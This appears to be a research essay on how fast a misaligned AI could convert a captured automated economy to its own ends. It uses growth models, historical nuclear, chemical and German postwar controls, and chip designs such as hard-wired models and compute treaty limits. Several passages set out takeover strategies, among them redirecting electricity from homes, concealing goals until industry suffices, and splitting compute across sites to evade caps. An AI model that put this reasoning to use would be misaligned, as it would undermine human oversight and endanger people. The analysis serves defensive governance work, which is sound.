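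Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) treats natural resources as a fixed input that capital can partly replace. In this model, capital cannot keep growing exponentially without technological progress. Long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources. If that share is 5 percent and technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy eventually grows 20 percent a year. That would be far faster than any past growth, but well below Binder's rates.

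These calculations describe what could happen once machines can do all the work. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is. Binder partly anticipates this objection by arguing that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology.

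### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The maximum-growth composition looks very different from the US economy now.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These six industries rise from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths, and machinery becomes 16 times as important as it is today. Robot manufacturing adds only 1.4 percent and data centers 0.5 percent. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, since prices would change enormously, but the direction of the shift is clear.

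By construction, this economy imports nothing and employs nobody, so it would meet Cotra's standard of self-sufficiency. Nearly all of its capital would have a high recovery fraction for an AI that wanted to survive without people. An actual economy with these proportions might still fail that standard, because even 398 categories are too broad to show whether an input such as photoresist, a small part of the chemical industry, is missing.

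Some readers of the series had a similar doubt about advanced chips. They thought that chip factories, with their long lead times and extremely complex equipment, would be the main obstacle to rapid growth. Binder was skeptical, because chips are a small part of the necessary capital and the economy could build extra factories to make up for the delays. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that his industry categories might hide the problem.

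### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were new capital of the same kind, the capital would double in about two years. They think superhuman management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. Building factories quickly would cost more, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of replacing workers. They estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

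Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself, which Binder put at six weeks. A $100,000 humanoid that did the work of six people earning $40,000 each would take five months, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches six months by similar reasoning. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen their estimate to one or two years, because doubling the robot population in five months would also require building new factories in weeks. Cheap AI labor shortens it to about a year. They trust this method less than the other, and at one point they describe the initial doubling time as "a few years".

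The agreement with Binder is reassuring about the order of magnitude, but it is not an independent check, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method. A single ratio for manufacturing also leaves out the power plants and mines that manufacturers depend on, and it can't show which industries would have to grow.

The largest difference is in later growth. Binder assumes that technology stays fixed, while Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, so that growth speeds up. They guess from the experience of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They use animals to estimate how fast growth could eventually get. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so machines with brains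 might do the same.

### Growing from a small seed

Suppose investors put a constant share *s* of the economy's output *Y* into a separate sector that can reproduce itself and reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital *K* grows by itself at rate *g* and also receives *sY* from outside each year:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If it starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

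Let *k* be the amount of capital needed for each dollar of annual output. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when *K* = *kY*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g*

Binder uses this model and takes *k* from the present US economy. In his data, the country had about $50 trillion of fixed assets, between two and three times annual GDP. With *k* = 3 and *g* = 0.59, the economy doubles in 4.5 years if 13 percent of output is invested and in 12.7 years if 0.1 percent is. Binder reports about five years and about twelve for the same shares, so a ratio of three fits his results reasonably well.

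That ratio is probably too high for a sector made of machines, since it describes an economy whose capital includes a lot of housing. A sector that grows at 0.59 a year by reinvesting its own output must produce at least 59 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, so its *k* cannot exceed about 1.7. Using 1.7 instead of three cuts the times to 3.7 and 11.7 years.

With either ratio, a 130-fold difference in investment changes the date by only about eight years. A small machine sector inside a large consumer economy is therefore safer than a large one, but not 130 times safer, because once the sector can reproduce itself, most of its expansion no longer depends on outside money.

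### How much goes into AI now

The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and expected to spend roughly double that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2025 figure is a little over 1 percent of US GDP, which was roughly $31 trillion. Binder puts consumption at about four-fifths of what people produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital.

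AI makes up a much larger share of the growth in spending than of total spending. Suppose US consumption rises by 5 percent in 2026, or about $1.2 trillion. The five firms' capital spending would rise by about $380 billion, nearly a third as much, even though consumption starts out about 65 times larger. This comparison is rough because not all of the firms' spending is on AI, some of it happens abroad, and much of it buys imported chips, which add to American investment but not to American GDP.

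If the same share of output went to a sector that could reproduce itself, doubling that share from 1.2 to 2.4 percent would let the economy double in about 7.3 years instead of 8.5. Present spending does not have this effect because it goes to data centers, which cannot build more of themselves. For now, it gives a misaligned AI more chips and power equipment, which are already the easiest assets to convert, and does much less to expand the industries that make them.

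Wachter and Wachter think the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending. A crash would slow new construction but leave in place what the firms had already built. Caballero, an MIT economist, argues that in AI booms generally, share prices can fall from an unsustainable peak while the capital stays. A failed AI company would probably sell its data centers to another.

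Consumption may also grow more slowly than capital without anyone choosing to neglect it. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without human labor, but consumer goods still require it. In one version of their model, consumption's growth rate equals capital's growth rate multiplied by capital's share in making consumer goods. If that share were one-third and capital grew at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, after five years capital would be 19 times larger and consumption 2.7 times larger. People would be much richer, and industry would be far more useful to an AI.

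### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

An economy with today's mix of industries cannot immediately grow at the maximum rate because it makes too little machinery and metal. Binder models the change in this mix with a simplified table of 71 industries. A planner chooses how much capacity to add in each industry, limited by what existing plants can supply, and keeps consumption at its present level. The table gives how many years energy output takes to reach two, four and eight times its starting level, excluding construction delays.

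| Assumptions | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing cost money, plants run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing cost money, plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Binder uses energy as a measure of the whole economy because every industry needs it. Energy is also slow to expand, since power plants take a lot of capital and the sector is already large, while machinery and metals double within months. Realistic construction delays lengthen the fastest case from 2.4 years to about four, and letting consumption grow lengthens it further.

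These results also give a rough estimate of how much the economy's current composition delays growth. With plants running around the clock, the 71-industry model has a maximum growth rate of 0.71 per year. An economy that already had the ideal mix of industries would reach eight times its energy output in ln(8)/0.71, or 2.9 years. Today's economy would take 4.9 years, a delay of two years. If plants keep their present hours, the maximum rate is 0.53, and the times are 3.9 years with the ideal mix and 7.7 years with today's, a delay of nearly four years.

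In the faster case, the US economy behaves roughly as if a quarter of its capital were in the ideal form and the rest did not exist. This estimate is a better guide to how useful the economy would be than the dollar value of its factories, but it covers only usefulness for growth, not for surviving a collapse or fighting a short war.

### Scrapping what already exists

To test whether tearing down shops and offices for parts would speed up growth, Binder let his planner demolish the capital of any industry and reuse a fraction of its components in new construction. Even when that fraction was unrealistically high, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner.

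He gives two reasons. Most existing capital is used to make things people need, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. And much of a fast-growing economy's excess capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

An AI that did not care about living standards would escape the first of these limits but not the second. It could close restaurants and clothing factories, but it could not readily convert houses to other uses. It might salvage some copper wire and timber from them, but Kermani and Ma's recovery rates suggest that even industrial equipment loses much of its value when its owner breaks up a business.

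Escaping the first limit could still help the AI a lot, because it could redirect what industries already produce. If half of an economy's electricity serves homes and shops, an AI that cut them off could double the supply to its factories in a day, provided the wires could carry it. Binder's planner takes at least 2.4 years to gain as much by building. His runs do not cover such a cutoff, because they require consumption to stay at or above its present level.

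The gain would be smaller in machinery, where an AI would need it most, because households buy little machinery and depriving them of it would free little. When Binder varied the share of output that people reinvest, raising it above about 70 percent brought no further acceleration, because the capital-goods industries could not expand any faster. A ruthless AI would get more electricity and steel but would still have to wait for machine tools.

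### Different goals, the same factories

A planner who wants as many shoes as possible ten years from now should expand the production of machinery, metals and power until near the end, then use this enlarged industry to build shoe factories. The early investments should be the same for a planner who wants artillery shells.

Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll highway. Drivers between two distant towns usually save time by taking the highway, even if it isn't the most direct road. Likewise, over a long enough horizon, the best plan is to move quickly to the maximum-growth composition, stay there most of the time, and turn toward the final goal only at the end.

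A model with one kind of capital shows how long the shared part lasts. Suppose a planner reinvests everything for most of *T* years and then makes final goods for the last *τ* years, without adding to its capital. Starting from capital *K*₀, it makes a total of

*gK*₀ × e^(*g*(*T* − *τ*)) × *τ*

final goods. This is largest when *τ* = 1/*g*, or about 1.7 years at *g* = 0.59. With ten years to work with, the planner should spend 8.3 years building capital and 1.7 years making shoes or shells. It ends up with about 23 times as many as if it had made them from the start.

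So if people were pursuing maximum growth, a misaligned AI that took over in the eighth year would find almost exactly the industry it would have built for itself, even though people had wanted homes and hospitals. Most recovery fractions for the usable stock would be close to 1 for any goal that could wait a few years.

The theorem does not apply to an AI that needs its final goods soon. At the same growth rate, a planner with less than 1.7 years should make final goods immediately, and in that case shoe factories are a very poor start for an AI that wants shells. The theorem also assumes that both planners use the same methods. An AI could leave out the offices, parking lots and safety barriers that a human-run factory needs, so some human capital would be useless to it even at the end.

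It is less certain that people would choose to stay near maximum growth. That would require continued demand for the machinery, and most people would want to enjoy some of the output before the tenth year. But demand could last for a long time. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Countries and companies would also have reasons to reinvest most of what they made to keep up with rivals, and in an arms race there is no obvious point at which either side has enough.

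### The delay that composition buys

Suppose a misaligned AI needs a usable stock of size *X* for some project. It takes over an economy with capital *K*, of which a fraction *c* is usable, and the usable part then grows at rate *g*. The AI reaches its target when *cK*e^(*gt*) = *X*, so

*t* = ln(*X*/*cK*) / *g*

Dividing *c* by four adds ln(4)/*g* to the wait, or about 2.3 years at *g* = 0.59. This delay is the same whether the AI's target is a thousand factories or a million.

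Dividing *K* by four has the same effect, because the formula contains only the product of *c* and *K*. This is the best argument for caring about composition. People could delay an AI by 2.3 years either by having a quarter as much industry or by having the full amount with a quarter as much of it usable to the AI. They would probably give up much less with the second choice, since they could still enjoy the houses and entertainment.

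The value of either choice depends heavily on the growth rate.

| Growth after the AI takes over | Doubling time | Delay from a fourfold cut | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year, typical of rich countries now | 35 years | 69 years | 115 years |
| 0.32 a year | 2.2 years | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.59 a year | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.95 a year | 9 months | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
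| Doubling at the rate of rats | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 20 weeks |

At ordinary growth rates, the composition of growth would protect people for generations. At Binder's rates it would protect them for a few years, and at the speeds Davidson and Hadshar think possible later, for a few months or less. So in a fast-growing automated economy, all growth does eventually become useful to an AI, but that could still take longer than a war.

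If people consume a large part of the economy's output, the economy grows more slowly while they run it, leaving less capital for an AI to take over at any given date. But after taking over, the AI can reinvest everything and grow the economy at the maximum rate.

### When a few years matter

A delay of 2.3 years matters little to an AI planning to spread through the solar system. It matters much more if people can use the time, for instance to switch off a system that has just revealed its goals. But the delay helps people only if the AI has to reveal its goals before it has the industry it needs. If it can wait, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027, people may spend the extra years building more factories for it. Its software may also improve in that time, perhaps enough to more than make up for a shortage of suitable machines.

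In a conflict, the AI may need more industry than its opponents, rather than a fixed amount. If it starts with a quarter of their usable stock and both sides grow at 0.59 a year, it will still have a quarter after ten years. The fourfold disadvantage is then permanent, which is much more serious than a delay. According to Binder, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year is worth four times the production.

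The AI's disadvantage lasts only while people's industry grows as fast as its own. If the AI reinvested everything and grew at 0.59 per year while its opponents continued to consume and grew at 0.32, it would close a fourfold gap in ln(4)/0.27, or about five years. An economy weighted toward consumer goods gives an AI less to capture, but it also gives people less to fight back with unless they can convert it quickly. That composition protects people more when the AI takes over a large part of industry at once than when it builds its own elsewhere.

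The delay formula also assumes that the AI has at least some of every input it needs, so it does not apply if a necessary input such as photoresist is missing.

Human labor may be the most important missing part. Binder considers an economy in which machines can do 19 tasks out of 20. The people freed from those 19 could all move to the last one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that would take about five years. An economy 20 times larger would be an enormous gain for an AI that kept people alive and working, but if the AI killed them, the whole economy would still stop because machines couldn't do the twentieth task.

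## Past attempts to make industry hard to convert

Industry can be useful to people and still be slow to convert to another purpose. Governments have tried several times to make it so, usually because they feared what another country might build. They have allowed power reactors while restricting bomb fuel, and allowed chemical plants to stay open once their owners had removed the equipment for making nerve gas. In Germany after 1945, the occupying powers left bicycle makers alone but planned to cut machine-tool capacity by nearly nine-tenths. The nuclear and chemical rules have lasted much longer than the German ones.

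### Conversion times for nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. That isotope makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and typically about 4 percent of power station fuel. Uranium below 20 percent is called low-enriched and is considered unsuitable for weapons, while uranium at 20 percent or above is called highly enriched. The same kind of plant can produce both, so it may not be possible to tell what the owner intends from the plant alone.

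Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore track the material. The agency's glossary gives a conversion time for each form of it, which is the time a country would need to turn that form into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other fresh compounds | 1–3 weeks |
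| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the country has already built the plants it needs, tested its methods and finished the other parts of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly, so they are close to the shortest possible times. The same assumption would be reasonable for an AI, which could finish its designs and software long before it started converting any equipment.

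The time it takes to convert nuclear material helps determine how often inspectors visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, discusses the principle that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly that time. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to check fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium every month, and low-enriched uranium once a year.

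Somebody must then act on what the inspectors find. In an analysis of a proposed nuclear agreement with Iran, the Washington Institute, a US research organization, counts both steps. The rule amounts to:

conversion time > detection time + action time

The US government wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce the material for a weapon. If Iran did not hide what it was doing, inspectors might need up to two weeks to notice, but delays and disputes could then take several months. The owner of a store of highly enriched metal could convert it in 7 to 10 days, which is too little time for a response however good the inspectors are.

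The standard also depends on how much material inspectors are looking for. The IAEA plans its checks around 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group cited by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, estimates that a technically advanced country could make a 20-kiloton weapon from much less, either 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

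Growth makes theft harder to detect even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms they are trying not to lose. A thief could take a little at a time, much as an AI could use a data center's idle hours.

Even so, the system covers most of the world. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had accepted the agency's broader inspection rules. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared.

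### Safer fuel and safer reactors

Many research reactors once ran on uranium enriched to about 93 percent, close to what a bomb-maker would want. In 1978 the United States began a program to replace this fuel with uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in a fuel plate, engineers had to pack in 4.7 times as much uranium, so they developed denser fuels. By the IAEA's estimates, the change lengthens the time needed to turn fresh fuel into bomb components from a few weeks to between 3 and 12 months.

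The program and its successors have converted or confirmed the closure of more than 100 reactors and isotope plants. Most converted reactors can still do nearly all their old work. A few high-performance reactors still use highly enriched fuel because they need an even denser replacement fuel, which has taken decades to develop.

The protection depends on enrichment plants staying scarce. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to just under 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade. A country with an enrichment plant could do the remaining tenth fairly quickly, but it is a very large obstacle for a university with a reactor and no centrifuges.

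The 1994 agreement with North Korea applied the same idea to whole reactors. North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors and its reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. In return, an international consortium would build two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each. The graphite reactors ran on natural uranium that North Korea could produce itself. Light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. They must also shut down to refuel, which outsiders can notice.

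Plutonium from normal power production is also less convenient for weapons. *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards* says that using it takes more steps and a more sophisticated way of setting off the bomb. But the IAEA puts nearly all plutonium in the same class. A large light-water reactor produces more than 200 kilograms a year, enough for 25 of the agency's 8-kilogram units. North Korea would have had plenty of plutonium, but no plant to separate it if it kept its promises.

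Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the agreement broke down. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its old reactor and tested a bomb in 2006. The consortium never finished the light-water reactors. The agreement had delayed plutonium production, but it left the dangerous equipment in place while the replacement reactors were under construction, and it did not stop North Korea from pursuing another route to a bomb.

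### Chemical weapons plants

A chemical company can use similar tanks, pumps and pipes to make a pesticide or a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, normally requires a country to destroy its weapons plants, but a country can ask to keep one for civilian work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, sets out the conditions in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.

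Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that converts a chemical weapons plant to peaceful use must destroy all specialized equipment and remove any feature of the buildings that sets them apart from an ordinary chemical works. The treaty defines specialized equipment largely by how it differs from normal commercial practice. Examples include vessels made of unusual corrosion-resistant alloys and enclosures for containing very toxic substances. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also counts any building that contains such equipment as specialized.

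Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a former weapons plant converted to civilian use may not produce or use the chemicals on the treaty's two most restricted lists, and it needs permission to make other highly toxic ones. The country must also explain how it will prevent the plant from keeping a standby weapons capability. For ten years after conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples.

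Some countries wanted to use their old weapons plants temporarily to destroy weapons. The treaty requires that restarting weapons production at such a plant take "no less time" than at a plant that is closed and under maintenance. Applying this test means judging which plant could restart faster, without predicting how long either would take. A rule for robots could likewise be based on whether an AI could convert a new design faster than an existing machine.

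The system has worked well for the 97 plants that countries declared. Inspectors have confirmed that the owners destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23. The system is much weaker against ordinary industrial chemicals. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found its forces responsible for attacks with chlorine. Water utilities and plastics makers use chlorine in large quantities, and turning it into a weapon takes no special equipment, so destroying such equipment cannot prevent these attacks.

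### Germany's limits on industry

In March 1946 the four powers occupying Germany agreed on a far broader plan, which sorted the whole economy by its usefulness in war. Germany would lose its capacity to make arms, aircraft, seagoing ships and 14 other products, including aluminum, heavy machine tools and synthetic fuel, though it could keep some of these plants until it could pay for imports. It could keep only as much steel, machinery and chemical capacity as a modest peacetime economy needed. Makers of furniture, glass and bicycles could expand as they liked.

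The plan therefore treated an industry as convertible if armies had depended on it before. It set no conversion time for any industry, and some of its numbers were negotiated. Time magazine reported that the limit on annual steel production, 5.8 million tons, was a compromise between a Soviet figure of 3 million and a British one of 12 million.

Some officials doubted from the start that the plan's aims were compatible. Murphy (1945), the US political adviser for Germany, sent Washington a report that examined the German economy three to five years ahead. It called the problem "insoluble", concluding that Germany could not disarm its industry, maintain the intended standard of living and pay for its own occupation all at once.

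The difficulty was mainly trade. Germany had to import food, and before the war metals, machinery and chemicals had earned two-thirds of the export income of what became the US and British zones. To replace that income, the unrestricted industries would have had to raise their exports by about 90 percent. The 7.5-million-ton ceiling on steel capacity also turned out to be too low to supply even the economy that the plan allowed. Leontief's tables are designed for finding this kind of mistake, because they show how much steel other industries need, including permitted ones such as bicycle making.

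Herbert Hoover, the former US president, toured Germany in early 1947. In a report printed in the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), he wrote that US and British taxpayers were spending nearly $600 million a year to keep Germans in their two zones from starving. He also argued that the rest of Europe could not recover without German production.

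Defenders of the original approach objected. In a June 1947 letter published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, one of them denied wanting to turn Germany into farmland and accused Hoover of wanting to rebuild the country without regard for the long-term consequences.

In August 1947, the United States and Britain largely gave up the limits on German industry in their zones. The *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (German History in Documents and Images, 1947) allowed these two zones a higher level of industry than the earlier plan had allowed all of Germany.

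| Industry | 1946 limit, all Germany | 1947 limit, US and British zones |
|---|---|---|
| Steel capacity | 7.5 million tons | 10.7 million tons |
| Heavy machinery | 432 million marks | 500 million marks |
| Machine tools | 74 million marks | 170 million marks |
| Passenger cars | 40,000 | 160,000 |

Most of the hunger had causes other than the ceilings. Germany had lost farmland in the east and taken in millions of refugees. The western zones were also so short of coal, food and transport that they made only about 3 million tons of steel in 1947, far less than the plan permitted. But the ceilings would have prevented a full recovery, and the occupying powers would have had to pay for the shortfall. The ceilings also limited the machinery and metals industries, which expand most in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

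Hoover still wanted Germany disarmed for a generation or more, until it had lost the "know-how" of war. That kind of delay would not work on an AI, because a stored copy of its weights would preserve its know-how.

### Joint control of coal and steel

Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed international control of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, in a 1944 memorandum that Teaching American History reproduces. He argued that the Allies would then not have to destroy the region's industry to prevent its misuse.

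The European Coal and Steel Community came closer to making industry hard to convert to war. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it in 1951 and gave a joint High Authority power over their coal and steel markets. The Authority could demand information from companies, fine them, review their investment plans and set production quotas in a crisis. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said that pooling production would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible".

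The European Coal and Steel Community changed who could direct the industry and made an arms program harder to hide. The mills remained just as suitable for making armor plate, and West German steel output passed 30 million tons a year by 1960. The members have not fought each other since, though American troops on their soil and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also helped keep the peace.

Joint control required a much smaller sacrifice than the 1946 limits because people kept the steel. But it works only if the partners can check one another. If all six governments had relied on the same misaligned AI for advice, having six votes instead of one would have added little protection.

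### Detection and secrecy

*Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 weapons technologies, offers an explanation of why some controls succeed. An agreement has to give each country enough information to catch cheating without exposing too many of the other's secrets. Countries need more information when military uses are harder to tell from civilian ones, and that difficulty depends partly on how quickly one can be converted to the other. Inspections do more damage when a country uses the technology widely, because an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many other products and weapons.

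| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Several ways to verify limits (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements that restrict inspections or do without them (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear, chemical) | Almost no working agreements (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

It is hard to tell from outside whether nuclear technology is civilian or military, but countries can let inspectors in because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider military concern.

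A technology can also become easier to control. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and nuclear missiles. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both as part of a proposed missile freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets looked different from them, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspections. The case shows that design and location can make a military use easier to recognize, although neither country had redesigned its rockets to help the negotiators.

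A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and repeated talks on banning antisatellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be nearly impossible to control by treaty, because its purpose is hidden in software and countries will use it everywhere. They suggest regulating what countries do with such technology instead of what they own. This approach responds to harm after it is done, so it would be a poor defense against a takeover.

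Their evidence is less direct for the machines an AI would need, because the study excludes components, such as microprocessors, and the means of production. They say that most of the excluded technologies would be widely used and hard to tell apart, and that no international agreement limits them, but also that countries have had little to gain from such limits. The failure to limit these technologies may therefore reflect a lack of motive more than a lack of feasibility. Germany's machine-tool limits are a partial exception, but the Allies imposed them on a defeated country.

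### What AI chips and robots have and lack

The nuclear and chemical controls rely on something scarce that the dangerous use needs and most civilian uses do not. They also provide a way to measure or compare how long conversion would take, and inspectors who can find a violation in time to act. The German plan had occupying armies to enforce it, but steel was not scarce, and civilian industry needed it too.

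| | Scarce ingredient | Conversion time | Chance to act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | Enrichment plants | 3–12 months | Good, if the site is known |
| Converted chemical weapons plants | Specialized equipment and restricted chemicals | Comparison with a closed plant | Good, if the plant is declared |
| German industry, 1946 | None | Not set | Good during the occupation |
| AI chips | The chips themselves | Minutes | Poor |
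| General-purpose robots | Possibly precision gearboxes | From minutes for a stored program to weeks for a new skill | Depends on the task |

The supply of advanced AI chips still depends on TSMC and ASML, which makes it easier to restrict. But civilian customers want the same chips that a misaligned AI would want, and nobody makes a chip comparable to 4 percent enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. A supplier can eventually stop a reactor by withholding fuel, but chips already in a data center can run for years without another delivery.

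Training a new model has a measurable conversion time. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 GB200 racks would need about ten days to train a recent frontier model. A site limited to 100 racks would need about 100 days, which would give inspectors longer to notice. The limit would not delay the use of an existing model, which a single rack can start running almost at once, and an AI might get around it by combining several small sites.

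Robots are somewhat easier to monitor, because some harmful uses, such as assembling drones, need deliveries of parts that somebody might notice. But a warehouse robot might need no new supplies to patrol a fence or repair a data center. Controlling the supply of precision gearboxes could help limit the production of new robots, but it would not show what existing robots were doing. As robots spread through homes and factories, inspections would expose more private and commercial information.

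For chips, the inequality is the hardest obstacle. If conversion takes minutes, people must detect it and act in less time than that, and no inspector can reach a data center that fast. People would need to install monitoring and a way to stop the chips beforehand, which several proposals for new AI hardware try to provide.

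## Chips and robots designed to be hard to convert

Designers can slow the conversion of a machine in two ways. They can leave out an ability that the unwanted use requires, just as power station fuel lacks the concentrated uranium-235 that a bomb needs. Or they can keep the ability but require permission to use it, like a phone that needs a passcode. A missing ability stays missing when someone else takes control, but the owner has to do without it too. Requiring permission lets the machine still do everything when the right people agree, but it gives no protection once the wrong party can grant permission.

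Engineers have studied permissions for AI chips in some detail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. None of the 20 is a chip that can run only one model, although a company already makes such a chip for commercial reasons.

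### Chips with one model built in

An ordinary AI chip reads a model's weights from memory, so an operator can replace the model in minutes. The Toronto startup Taalas builds the weights into the transistors, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains. Its first chip, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times as many as its best competitor. He adds that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a running cost of 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with 20 to 49 cents on general-purpose chips. However, the chip's output quality is lower because Taalas had to store the weights at very low precision.

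This design blocks the quickest way to convert captured chips, which is to load a different model onto them. It also prevents the chips from training a new model. An AI that captured a fleet of HC1s could run only Llama 3.1 8B on them, even if someone later invented a better model.

But the built-in model will work on whatever requests it receives. If that model is misaligned, the design only prevents people from replacing it. Operators can also adjust the model's behavior with small sets of extra weights, so the circuits don't fully fix what it does.

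Changing the model requires a new chip, which takes about two months, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). Conversion would therefore take months instead of minutes for an AI that controls a working chip factory. An AI that controls only data centers could not convert the chips.

Hard-wired chips will probably supplement convertible chips rather than replace them. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and use its hard-wired technology alongside AMD's general-purpose AI chips. AMD has since completed the purchase, for up to $2.9 billion. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on denser chips by this winter. At the density of its HC1 chip, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips.

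### Chips that run models but train them poorly

A less extreme design would run any model but make training slow. The designer could cut back on memory, numerical precision and the links between chips, which training needs more than inference does. Buyers already want chips built for inference, but manufacturers design these for speed and low cost. Any weakness at training is a side effect, so the next version may train better.

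Memory limits may not stop machines built to run AI models from being used to train them. By the earlier figures, training a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 terabytes. Running Kimi K2.6 for 1,000 agents with inputs of 128,000 tokens takes about 5 terabytes, mostly for stored results. Four machines that could each serve those agents would therefore have enough memory to train a model of the same size. Designers would have to rely mainly on slow links and low precision to make training difficult.

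Even a chip that could not train models at all could still run copies of a misaligned model well and do much of the computation for reinforcement learning. The design mainly stops an AI from using captured chips to build a successor, which matters a great deal if the AI is not yet capable enough to take over, but very little if it is.

### What the proposed treaty would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty based on the difference between training and inference. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of a recent frontier run, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. People could go on using existing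 models, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Sixteen H100s working at a third of their peak 8-bit rate would need about 11 days to reach the lower threshold and three years to reach the upper one. But they have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, more than enough to hold Kimi K2.6. The limit would therefore greatly slow training a model but hardly affect running a few copies of an existing one.

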